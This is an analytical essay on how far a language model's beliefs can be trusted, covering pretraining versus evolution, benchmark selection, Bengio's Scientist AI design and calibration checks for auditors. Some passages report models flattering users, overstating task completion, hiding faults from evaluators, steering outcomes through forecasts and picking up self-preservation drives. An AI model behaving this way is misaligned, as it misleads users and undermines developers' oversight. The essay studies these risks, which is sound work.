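People get the belief that Canberra is in Australia, and nearly all beliefs like it, from learning within their own lifetimes rather than from evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, conservatively estimates that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes a single step. His subject is whether the abilities of AI systems will jump suddenly, but his figures are also some evidence that natural selection is the wrong thing to compare with pretraining.

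Scott Alexander's 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, proposes a better match, comparing pretraining to learning in the brain and the companies that design AI systems to evolution. It relies on predictive processing, a theory in neuroscience on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts itself to reduce the error. Knowing about tigers, for example, helps the brain predict the sight of a tiger's pounce and the pain of its bite. The last row of the table extends the comparison to rewards.

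| Process | In humans | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| Selection from outside | Natural selection among genomes | Developers' choices among models and training methods |
| Learning by prediction | Predicting the senses, if the theory is right | Pretraining |
| Learning from reward | Pleasure, pain and other people's approval | Reward-based training |

If learning by prediction protects a language model from convenient falsehoods, it should also protect Paul, the hominid who runs from a tiger because he thinks that is the way to stroke it. He expects to end up stroking a friendly cat. When that doesn't happen, a brain that learns from failed predictions will change something.

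Pretraining still has some advantages over evolution. Evolution shaped the animal's senses, starting assumptions and way of learning, so it can keep a useful bias in place. False alarms about tigers waste some energy, but missing a tiger can be fatal, so evolution could wire in a tendency to false alarms that experience never removes. A base model that forecast too many tigers would have a higher loss. An animal can also influence what it senses, whereas a base model can't choose its training text. If accurate prediction were an animal's only aim, it could sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens, and philosophers have long discussed why real animals don't.

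How much of human learning works by prediction is an open question. The Astral Codex Ten essay takes its definition of the theory from Wikipedia and admits that its example, a child who learns addition by predicting the teacher's next word, is oversimplified. But the objection needs only the claim that failed expectations correct many beliefs, which few would deny. So the defence of base models also applies to human beliefs about food, predators and terrain. It doesn't cover Plantinga's tribe of witch-believers, because their false belief never leads to a failed prediction. A base model could have errors of the same kind.

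### Errors that the writers share

A base model could predict text perfectly and still reproduce every mistake that all its writers share. The writers are evolved animals, so if natural selection left them with systematic errors, those errors are in the training text. *Are language models rational?* points to another difference. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, even when their evidence about it conflicts, whereas models learn from text, which is full of contradictions. There is therefore no obvious reason to expect a model that captures its data well to be coherent.

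Text still carries information about things as well as about opinions. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe language models as a further link in a chain of testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned the words from others who had dealt with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière also collect evidence that language models preserve structure from the world. In 2021, Bastien Liétard and colleagues could predict the GPS coordinates of places from language models' representations better than chance. Another group compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images, and found that a linear formula could translate the internal representations of one kind into those of the other.

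Colour is a good example of what such a chain passes on. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that language models arrange colour words in a pattern similar to CIELAB, a colour space in which distances reflect how different two colours look to people. Violet and red lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum but look alike because of how human vision works, and text passes this resemblance on to models that cannot see. But textbooks also print wavelengths, so a model can learn the physical order too.

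Whether a model could detect an error that writers share depends on whether the text would read differently if the writers were right. Suppose builders always announce confidently that a project will finish by June, but only 30% of projects do. Later texts report when each building opened. A model that followed the announcements and gave an opening by June a probability of 0.9 would have an average loss of 1.64 nats on those reports. A model that corrected for the builders' optimism and gave it a probability of 0.3 would have an average loss of 0.61 nats. Pretraining therefore favours representing the error, even if every builder makes it. The same model would still write an optimistic announcement when prompted to continue a builder's text.

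Errors of perception can come to light in the same way. People see the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal, but they also measure the lines and write down the result. But if the witch tribe wrote books, they would describe every object as a witch. A model trained on those books could predict which witches are edible even if no passage in them depended on whether witches exist.

Recording more of human experience would not remove errors like these. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything that millions of people sense and do, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Such a model would have far more information about the world than one trained on text, but all of it would come through human senses. Instruments are a better remedy because a thermometer's errors have nothing to do with what helped our ancestors survive, although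 people still decide what to measure and which readings to publish.

It also doesn't always help that the text has so many authors. If 101 witnesses each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all rely on the same faulty instinct, the majority is right only as often as one witness. A bias that everyone has inherited is a shared error of this kind. Inherited bias is therefore most serious in subjects where nobody records an outcome, such as much of philosophy, where Plantinga also thought the doubt about human minds was strong. It is less serious in theoretical science, because scientists test predictions by experiment and write up the results.

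### Developers as breeders

Developers train many models, compare them on standard tests called benchmarks, and build on the ones that do well. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, call this process a dual optimization. Gradient descent optimizes each model during training, and an evolution-like process then selects among the finished models. They roughly estimate that laboratories and companies have tested millions of models over the past few decades. Once developers keep the models that do well on a benchmark and train new ones to pass it, the benchmark becomes part of the objective.

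In discussing how children learn language, Chemla and Nefdt argue that the success of language models can't show that an unspecialised learner could master grammar, because developers selected these models for handling language well. Similarly, if a leading model answers questions accurately, we can't credit pretraining alone, because developers chose that model over others for its accuracy.

Selecting models by their test scores also favours lucky ones. Suppose 20 models each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and a developer tests them on 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 72.7% on average, although no model is better than the others. The developer will publish the top-scoring model with a score that overstates its accuracy.

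Whether this second process brings back the doubt about evolved minds depends on how closely it resembles natural selection. Boudry and Friederich examine this in *The Selfish Machine?*, though their worry is that competition will make AI systems selfish. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, because individuals vary, some variants do better than others, and the successful ones pass on their traits. But developers borrow ideas from competitors, redesign whole systems at once and can partly foresee the effects of a change, while natural selection mostly works by small, undirected variations within separate lines of descent.

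They therefore compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which people choose which individuals reproduce. Breeders have produced both gentle and vicious dogs, because the outcome depends on what the breeder wants. This counts in the developers' favour, since they can aim at accuracy, while natural selection has no aims.

Boudry and Friederich also quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A breeder can easily see which dogs bite, but a developer can exclude models that give false answers only if somebody checks the answers. Sales are an even rougher test of accuracy, because customers who can't tell a confident error from a fact will reward both. Boudry and Friederich note that a product can succeed by satisfying its customers or just by manipulating them into buying. A system that understood how developers were judging it could also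 hide its faults, though Boudry and Friederich point out that an argument from such deception already assumes that the system has motives of its own.

Selecting among models is nevertheless a poor way for developers to put particular beliefs into a model. Choosing one model out of 1,000 adds at most about 10 bits of information, because ten yes-or-no choices are enough to pick out one of 1,024 options. That is far too little to determine what a model represents about rivers or drug doses, but it is enough to settle general habits, such as whether a model guesses when it is unsure. It can also settle which training method developers use for the next generation. Evolution similarly selects how brains learn and leaves most of the learning to experience. Developers can put more information into a model if they train it on the benchmarks themselves, because gradient descent then adjusts every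 weight to the test.

### Forecasts that change later text

A base model can't change the text it trains on, but it can change what later models train on, because people publish text that models wrote and developers collect it.

Suppose 60% of the texts on a question repeat a popular mistake, and models write half of all new texts on it. Each new model learns from the latest texts and predicts them as well as possible. The table shows the share of texts that contain the mistake over time, under different assumptions about who copies what.

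| How people and models write | At the start | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models give each answer as often as the text does, and people keep to 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Models always write the most common answer, and people keep to 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Models always write the most common answer, and people repeat the latest texts | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% |

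The last row is the worrying one, because the forecasts improve as the mistake becomes more common. The best possible loss on this question falls from 0.673 nats when 60% of texts contain the mistake to 0.199 when 95% do. The model forecasts the text accurately at every stage, and that accuracy doesn't depend on whether the answer is true.

In pretraining, this is drift, and the model has no incentive to encourage it. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to text that already exists, so it never favours a forecast because of its effect on future text. The drift can also reverse. If a fifth of new texts come from people who check the facts and always get them right, and everyone else, including the models, repeats the latest proportions, the mistake's share falls from 60% to 48% and then to 38%. Independent observations, such as thermometer readings, keep the text from drifting away from the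 facts.

The position is different when a system's output comes before the event on which its score depends. Suppose a school tells its pupils a model's estimate of their chance of failing. A forecast of 0.9 discourages a pupil so much that her chance of failing becomes 0.9, a forecast of 0.1 encourages her so much that it becomes 0.1, and a forecast of 0.5 leaves it at 0.5. All three forecasts are then accurate, but the expected log loss is 0.325 nats for either extreme forecast and 0.693 for the middle one. If developers rewarded the model for a low loss, it would learn to make forecasts that push pupils towards passing or failing, and the score would not favour passing. A proper scoring rule makes honest forecasts the best policy only if announcing a forecast doesn't change the outcome.

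When a model is trained on users' reactions, it can affect what it is predicting, because users read its reply before reacting. So a predictive objective isn't enough protection by itself. The system must also be unable to affect what it predicts, and ordinary pretraining meets this condition almost completely within a single run.

### Theories on which pretraining comes off worse

All of this assumes that a base model's internal states are about the world, so they can be right or wrong about it. Some philosophers doubt this, and think reward-based training may give a model states that are about the world.

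Coelho Mollo and Millière begin from mainstream theories of how an internal state can represent something. On these theories, the state must carry information about the thing and have a history that gives it the function of carrying that information. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges because natural selection favoured animals in which they did. If such a neuron fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents because it has failed at its function, and its firing could not be a mistake if it had no function.

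They argue that a language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and that success at this depends on language alone. Reward-based training can give the model a further function. If raters judge whether its replies are truthful, the facts affect which internal states survive the training, and a false reply counts as a failure. A base model might have such functions only in special cases, such as games like Othello, where predicting moves requires tracking the board. This reverses the order in the three-premise argument, which casts doubt on reward-based training, the stage that on their account ties the model to the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that a direct link to things in the world is what matters, but holds that how a language model could have one is still an unsolved problem.

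*Are language models rational?* reaches a similar conclusion about belief. A false belief is defective even if it is useful, whereas nothing has gone wrong if you imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant and you aren't. A base model's states have the job of fitting the training data, and a false model of the world that was simpler than the true one might do that job best. The base model would then be working as it should, so the paper argues that its states aren't beliefs. Training that rewards truthfulness could turn them into beliefs, as could giving the model a camera or training it on text that developers chose because it was true. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough.

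Shanahan also thinks it is misleading to speak of a bare language model's beliefs, but his reason is that the model does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot.

Grzankowski and colleagues use two products to explain how further training could change what a model is for. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner. When children began to play with it, its makers added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues see little evidence that its makers have redesigned the basic product for that purpose, so they still count it as a water displacer. On this view, a base model can get the function of answering factual questions by being trained to answer them, but not just by being asked them.

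These theories determine what counts as a mistake, not how many mistakes a system makes. A watch that runs five minutes slow is wrong about the time, but a painted clock on a stage set isn't, even if it happens to be closer to the right time, because it was never meant to tell the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that representing something doesn't require accuracy. Prey animals may often represent a predator that isn't there. A chatbot could therefore have real beliefs, many of them false, while a base model could have states that match the world but aren't beliefs.

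The argument also risks ruling out too much, because it seems to apply to animals. The final standard in pretraining is the loss on text, and in evolution it is reproduction. Neither standard includes truth. If that left a base model's states without any bearing on the world, the same should hold for animals' states. Yet these theories accept that natural selection can give neurons the function of detecting edges, because detecting edges helped animals reproduce. A state that tracks the length of a bridge could have a similar history in a base model, because the length affects many of the texts the model has to predict. In a 2026 blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask only that training selected a state because the information it carries helped the system succeed. Pretraining could meet that condition wherever facts improve forecasts, and their own board-game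 example already allows this in a small world.

Reward-based training has the opposite problem, since its link to the facts may be looser than it appears. *Are language models rational?* concedes that human feedback may connect a model only to what the raters believe. In the virtual shop that Liang and colleagues built, the assistant was rewarded for saying whatever satisfied a customer who couldn't check its claims. If functions come from what training rewarded, those claims acquired the function of pleasing customers.

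Even a well-grounded state need not match a human concept. In the same post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly "alien", because the model's history and conditions for success are so unlike ours. A network might track some feature of the world that helps it predict text but that people have no word for. Asking whether the state is true of "dogs" or "rain" could then be misleading, even if the state is accurate about that feature.

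### A narrower claim

The premises survive only with changes. Natural selection rewards outcomes, but most human beliefs come from learning, some of it by prediction. Reward-based training can favour truth where the scorer checks for it. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, but of text, and with no guarantee of one coherent picture of the world behind the forecasts. What remains is a difference of degree:

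Pretraining scores predictions directly and in great detail, on text that the predictions cannot change. A false representation that affects those predictions is therefore less likely to go undetected than a false belief under selection for survival or training for approval. This is a reason to expect accuracy about text, and also about the world wherever the text records how things turned out independently of what its writers believed.

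This version doesn't compare base models with people overall. A person who doubts a report about the length of a bridge can measure the bridge, while a base model in pretraining has only the reports that others wrote.

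## How far should a language model's picture of the world be trusted?

A model's training history gives reasons to expect accuracy on some subjects and errors on others. People can also ask the model questions and check its answers.

### Testing from outside

Someone who concludes that evolution has made his reasoning unreliable has used that reasoning to reach the conclusion, so if it is true, he has grounds to doubt it. Someone who doubts a language model doesn't have this problem, because her reasons come from what she knows about its training and don't depend on the model being reliable. She can also test the model in ways nobody can test a human mind, such as asking it the same question a thousand times without it remembering the earlier attempts.

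The people who write tests for language models have evolved minds too, and the models learn from text that people like them wrote. Suppose the common view in some field is wrong on 10% of questions, and the answer key follows the common view. A model that repeats the common view scores 100%, while a model that is right every time scores 90%, so developers who choose by score will choose the less accurate one. Answer keys can also be too strict. Terven and colleagues graded answers by matching them against lists of accepted wordings, and they note that a correct answer fails if its wording is not on the list.

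Measurements, and events that happen after the model has answered, are better ways to check its answers because they don't depend on what most people believe. Someone who distrusts even these is raising Plantinga's general doubt, which covers everything people know and isn't specific to language models. Still, nobody can reasonably trust a model's answers more than the tests that support them.

Some claims, such as those about what Julius Caesar was thinking as he crossed the Rubicon, can't be tested at all. Others, such as forecasts of the sea level in 2100, can't be tested in time to be useful. On these subjects the argument from origins applies in full, because there is no track record to weigh against it.

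### What a track record can show

Suppose a model is right about either 95% or 60% of questions on European geography, and we don't know which. We ask it 50 questions chosen at random from that subject, and it gets 47 right. To see how strongly this favours the first hypothesis, we divide the probability of the result under one by its probability under the other:

$$\frac{0.95^{47}\times 0.05^{3}}{0.60^{47}\times 0.40^{3}}\approx 4.7\text{ million}$$

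Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by this number. Suppose the argument from origins had persuaded a doubter that the 60% figure was a thousand times more probable than the 95% figure. After the fifty-question test, she should instead think the 95% figure about 4,700 times more probable than the 60% figure.

The result is sensitive to errors because each extra wrong answer divides the ratio by about 12.7. A score of 41 would support the two hypotheses almost equally, and 40 would favour the 60% figure by 11 to 1. The test is also poor at separating similar hypotheses. For example, a score of 47 out of 50 favours 95% over 90% by only 1.6 to 1.

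The calculation assumes that the questions are independent and that the model hasn't memorised the answer key. The second assumption is hard to check. Terven and colleagues chose test questions that were new to their own study, but point out that the questions could still have been in the model's pretraining data.

The record is also evidence only about questions like those tested. Suppose all 50 questions were about large cities and major rivers. The model might be right 95% of the time on all European geography, or 95% of the time on well-known places and 60% of the time on obscure villages. Any score on this test is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the test doesn't change the odds set by the argument from origins. The training history favours the second hypothesis, because villages appear in far fewer texts.

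### Where the training history points

| Kind of question | Example | How to check an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Densely documented facts | How far away is the Moon? | Reference works, or measurement |
| Rare facts | When was a certain village schoolteacher born? | The parish register, if it survives |
| Matters where the common view is wrong | Can lightning strike the same place twice? | Observations that don't rely on the common view |
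| Questions no person has answered | Will a new alloy crack in the cold? | An experiment, or a proof in mathematics |
| Questions where the answer affects the reward | Is my business plan any good? | Results, often years later |

We should expect language models to give accurate answers about the Moon's distance, because texts about eclipses, radio delays and the Apollo landings all depend on it. Developers can also train a model against known answers. Most of the remaining risk of error comes from unusual wording and from long replies that become less accurate as they go on.

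If we ask a model for the schoolteacher's birthday, we should expect a false date or an admission of ignorance. Pretraining gives the model little or no information about the date, and post-training may have taught it to guess, so a precise answer isn't evidence that it knows. Letting the model look up the birthday in the register helps, but the model can still misread the entry. Terven and colleagues cite a distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with a document or instruction the model was given. Misreading the register is a faithfulness error.

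When the common view is wrong, a model is more likely to avoid the mistake if someone has published the correction. Thousands of pages explain that lightning often strikes the same tall building, so a model has probably learned both the myth and the correction, and post-training can favour the correction. If the evidence exists only in scattered records that nobody has interpreted, as with the cause of stomach ulcers in 1975, we should expect the model to repeat the mistake confidently, and most testers would mark its answer as correct.

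Neither kind of training has scored the model's answer to a question that nobody has answered. The answer will be right only if something the model learned for other purposes also covers the new case. There is some reason to expect this in mathematics and programming, because developers can reward correct solutions to many similar problems. Readers can also check a proof without trusting its source. For the alloy, it is safest to assume that the model's answer is what a well-read engineer would guess. That guess may be a good reason to run the experiment, but it can't replace it.

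The last kind is broader than it seems. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, explains that developers use rewards only to adjust the network during training, but that afterwards the system still behaves as if the rewards were coming. On his account, we should expect flattery wherever raters rewarded it during training. This includes praise for a user's work, and probably also a model's reports that it has finished a task.

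Because the direction of this bias is predictable, the answers can still be useful. Suppose half of all business plans are good, and a model praises 95% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. Its praise raises the probability that a plan is good only from 50% to 58%, while its criticism lowers it to 14%. A user should therefore give the model's criticism much more weight than its praise.

### Scientist AI

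Bengio wants to build a system that is trained on prediction but not on outcomes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it Scientist AI. The paper defines an agent by its intelligence, its goals and its affordances, meaning the ways it can act on the world. Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence but no goals or affordances. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it.

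Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the design in most detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They see a danger in both stages of current training. A model that imitates human writing may also pick up the writers' drives, such as self-preservation, and a model rewarded for winning approval learns to influence the people who rate it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two changes meant to remove these dangers.

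The first is to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Before training, a program rewrites each piece of text as a statement with its source attached. For example, a website's claim that the Earth is accelerating upwards becomes the statement that the Flat Earth Society FAQ said so in 2025. This statement is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the data as plain facts. The system, called the Predictor, must explain why each source made its claim, and "X is true" is always one of the possible explanations.

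Suppose 100 websites give a bridge's length as 900 metres and one survey gives it as 800. A model that imitates text would assign 900 a probability of about 0.99. Now suppose the websites copy an old brochure and would print 900 whatever the true length was, while the surveyor picks the right one of the two figures 95% of the time. The websites then provide no evidence about the length. If the two lengths were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives 800 metres a probability of 0.95.

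To get this right, the Predictor has to work out which sources copy others and which make their own measurements. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will usually favour true claims, because one fact can explain many different reports, but they say this assumption needs testing. Krestnikov's small models showed no general preference for a true rule over a consistent false one. This is some reason for caution, although his training text had no source labels. The design may also not help with the witch tribe's books, where the Predictor's conclusion would depend on which explanation it favoured before seeing the data.

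The second change is that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and developers choose between versions using only that data. They can later add observations of what its answers led to to the data for a new training run, but they can't use those observations to pick the version with the best effects. Even releasing two versions and keeping the one customers liked better would break this rule.

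The Predictor can answer a question directly, or it can use a second component, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might suggest the steps of a proof. The Predictor gives each step a probability and combines the probabilities. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes this as a neutral estimator checking the output of a generator.

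Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean calibrated and free of strategy. An honest system can still be wrong, because it aims for the best probability given the data, and the data may be poor. They also don't guarantee that the system would find the truth about morality. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio went further and claimed that we can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, and that it may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The formal result is weaker, showing that unjustified confidence becomes vanishingly rare as computation grows, but not how rare it would be in a system of any particular size.

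### The argument that it would be safe

Ordinary program code surrounds the Predictor and releases or withholds its answers. For each answer, the code queries the Predictor for how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If the probability of harm is 0.001 without the answer and 0.002 with it, the increase is 0.69. The code withholds the answer if the increase reaches a limit set by the designers.

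A dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm again and again. Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by their training loss and prove that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor})\;\le\; C\times R$$

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss group before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. R is expected to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors, and C is expected to be small because training contains no signal that favours those errors.

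They illustrate R with a mental-health chatbot whose replies the Predictor screens. For the chatbot to harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to make 100 wrong safety judgements about each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

That figure depends mostly on the assumption that the errors are independent. A single mistaken idea, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If one Predictor in a hundred had that idea, the share would be about 1%. Bengio and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and they argue that a systematic mistake like this would conflict with other things the Predictor has to get right. They concede that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice, and that experiments could show that R is large but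 could not prove that it is small. The theorem's proof takes only a few lines, so the case for safety depends on the estimates of C and R.

### Objections and replies

Bengio's critics doubt that prediction can be separated so neatly from agency. On the LessWrong forum's page for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter imagined an AI that only classifies chess moves by quality. It would become a chess player as soon as someone used its classifications to choose moves, although nothing inside it would have changed. Bengio and colleagues accept that people can build agents around the Predictor. They reply that the agency would then be in code that auditors can read, while the Predictor would stay honest. Their safety case doesn't cover such agents, though. In an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio said he believed the Predictor could become a capable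 agent and keep its guarantees. The paper published in July still lists the safety of such agents as future work.

This objection is a weaker reason to distrust the Predictor's answers. If the Predictor rates a chess move accurately, the rating is still accurate when somebody plays the move.

Predictions can also change what they predict, as when a forecast of failure discourages a pupil. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor can estimate what would happen if it released a given forecast, without ever being rewarded in training for the result. If several forecasts would come true once released, the surrounding code chooses between them by a published rule, such as taking the one with the least predicted harm. In the school example, the code would release a forecast that the pupil's chance of failing is 0.1. That forecast would be accurate partly because the designers' rule had selected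 it.

Bengio and colleagues test the idea on a simple case. A number moves one step left or right at random, and any probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the Predictor forecasts for a step to the right becomes the true probability. The Predictor could steer the number towards 10 by forecasting "right" whenever it was below 10 and "left" whenever it was above. Their formal version of consequence invariance rules this out, because it requires the pull on one side of zero to mirror the pull on the other. Steering towards zero meets that requirement, so it isn't ruled out. They acknowledge this gap and haven't analysed how many real outcomes have the symmetry that protection requires.

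*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* questions the aim of building an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself. The 2026 design partly addresses this by letting the Predictor reason about its own released answers. A separate problem, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, is that those answers might not reflect everything the Predictor represents internally. Requiring it to reason in explicit sentences should help, because auditors can read the steps, but Bengio and colleagues admit that the network could still contain representations it never puts into words.

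Others worry that a system that can't run experiments or search for information might lose out to one that can. Bengio and colleagues answer that the surrounding code can search, call tools and run simulations, provided that it does so to reduce error on the current question. No experiment has yet shown that agents built this way are more capable, but according to 80,000 Hours, which published the interview, Bengio thinks they might be, because they would reason more clearly.

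LawZero would have to train the Predictor from scratch rather than start from an existing language model, because the Predictor's guarantees depend on training with labelled sources. The program that labels the sources isn't finished either, because Bengio and colleagues specify only what it has to do. Wiblin reports critics' concern that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because the leading systems are improving so fast and cost so much to match. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany have committed 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, part of which will pay for computing infrastructure. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) describes plans to demonstrate the first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems.

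Until those products exist, the proposal gives reasons to expect accuracy but has no track record. Even a successful Predictor would need outside tests, so *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that includes independent verification and operational controls.

### Checks for users and auditors

For models already in use, the most direct check is to test calibration one subject at a time. An auditor collects questions with known answers, asks the model for an answer and a confidence figure for each, and checks whether about 90% of the answers it calls 90% certain are right. She needs a fair number of these answers, because even a perfectly calibrated model has a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer right out of 20. With 200 answers, a score as low as 80% would be strong evidence of overconfidence. She should repeat the test for each subject, because the answer filter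 that Terven and colleagues adjusted on one set of trivia questions did badly on another.

A user can't tell from calibration alone which answers to believe, because a calibrated model may give them all the same confidence. Error rates can mislead too. Suppose a model declines to answer 90 of 100 questions and gets 4 of the other 10 wrong. It is wrong on 4% of all the questions but in 40% of the answers it gives. Terven and colleagues warn against confusing these two rates, and the second matters more to someone who has just read an answer.

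When developers publish both the base and post-trained versions of a model, an auditor can compare them, for example by asking each for the schoolteacher's birthday 100 times. If the base model's dates are scattered and the post-trained model gives the same date nearly every time, post-training has added confidence without adding knowledge. The base model continues whatever kind of text it receives, so she should give it a context that suggests a careful writer, such as the opening of a reference entry. Post-training also improves some answers by removing popular misconceptions, so she still needs an answer key to see which version is right. Outsiders usually can't get the base version of a leading commercial model, so checking one this way requires the developer's cooperation.

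A third check is to ask the same thing in different ways. Terven and colleagues describe a method by Sebastian Farquhar and others that samples several answers and treats wide variation in their meaning as a sign of arbitrary error. This works well for birthdays but fails for popular myths, where a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

Asking a model opposite questions exposes other faults. If a model gives "the bridge is safe" a probability of 0.8 and "the bridge is unsafe" a probability of 0.6, the two figures add up to 1.4 when they should add up to 1. *Are language models rational?* points out that a demand for coherence doesn't include instructions for meeting it. Similarly, the auditor learns that at least one figure is wrong, but not which.

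She can also change who seems to be asking. Suppose she asks a model 100 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a user who hopes for a yes and once as a user who hopes for a no, and its answer changes on 30 of them. In each of those 30 cases one of the two answers must be wrong, so at least 30 of the 200 answers, or 15%, are wrong. She can work this out without knowing any of the right answers, so it is one of the few checks that work on questions nobody can settle. The result is only a minimum, and it would be zero for a model that always gave both users the same false answers.
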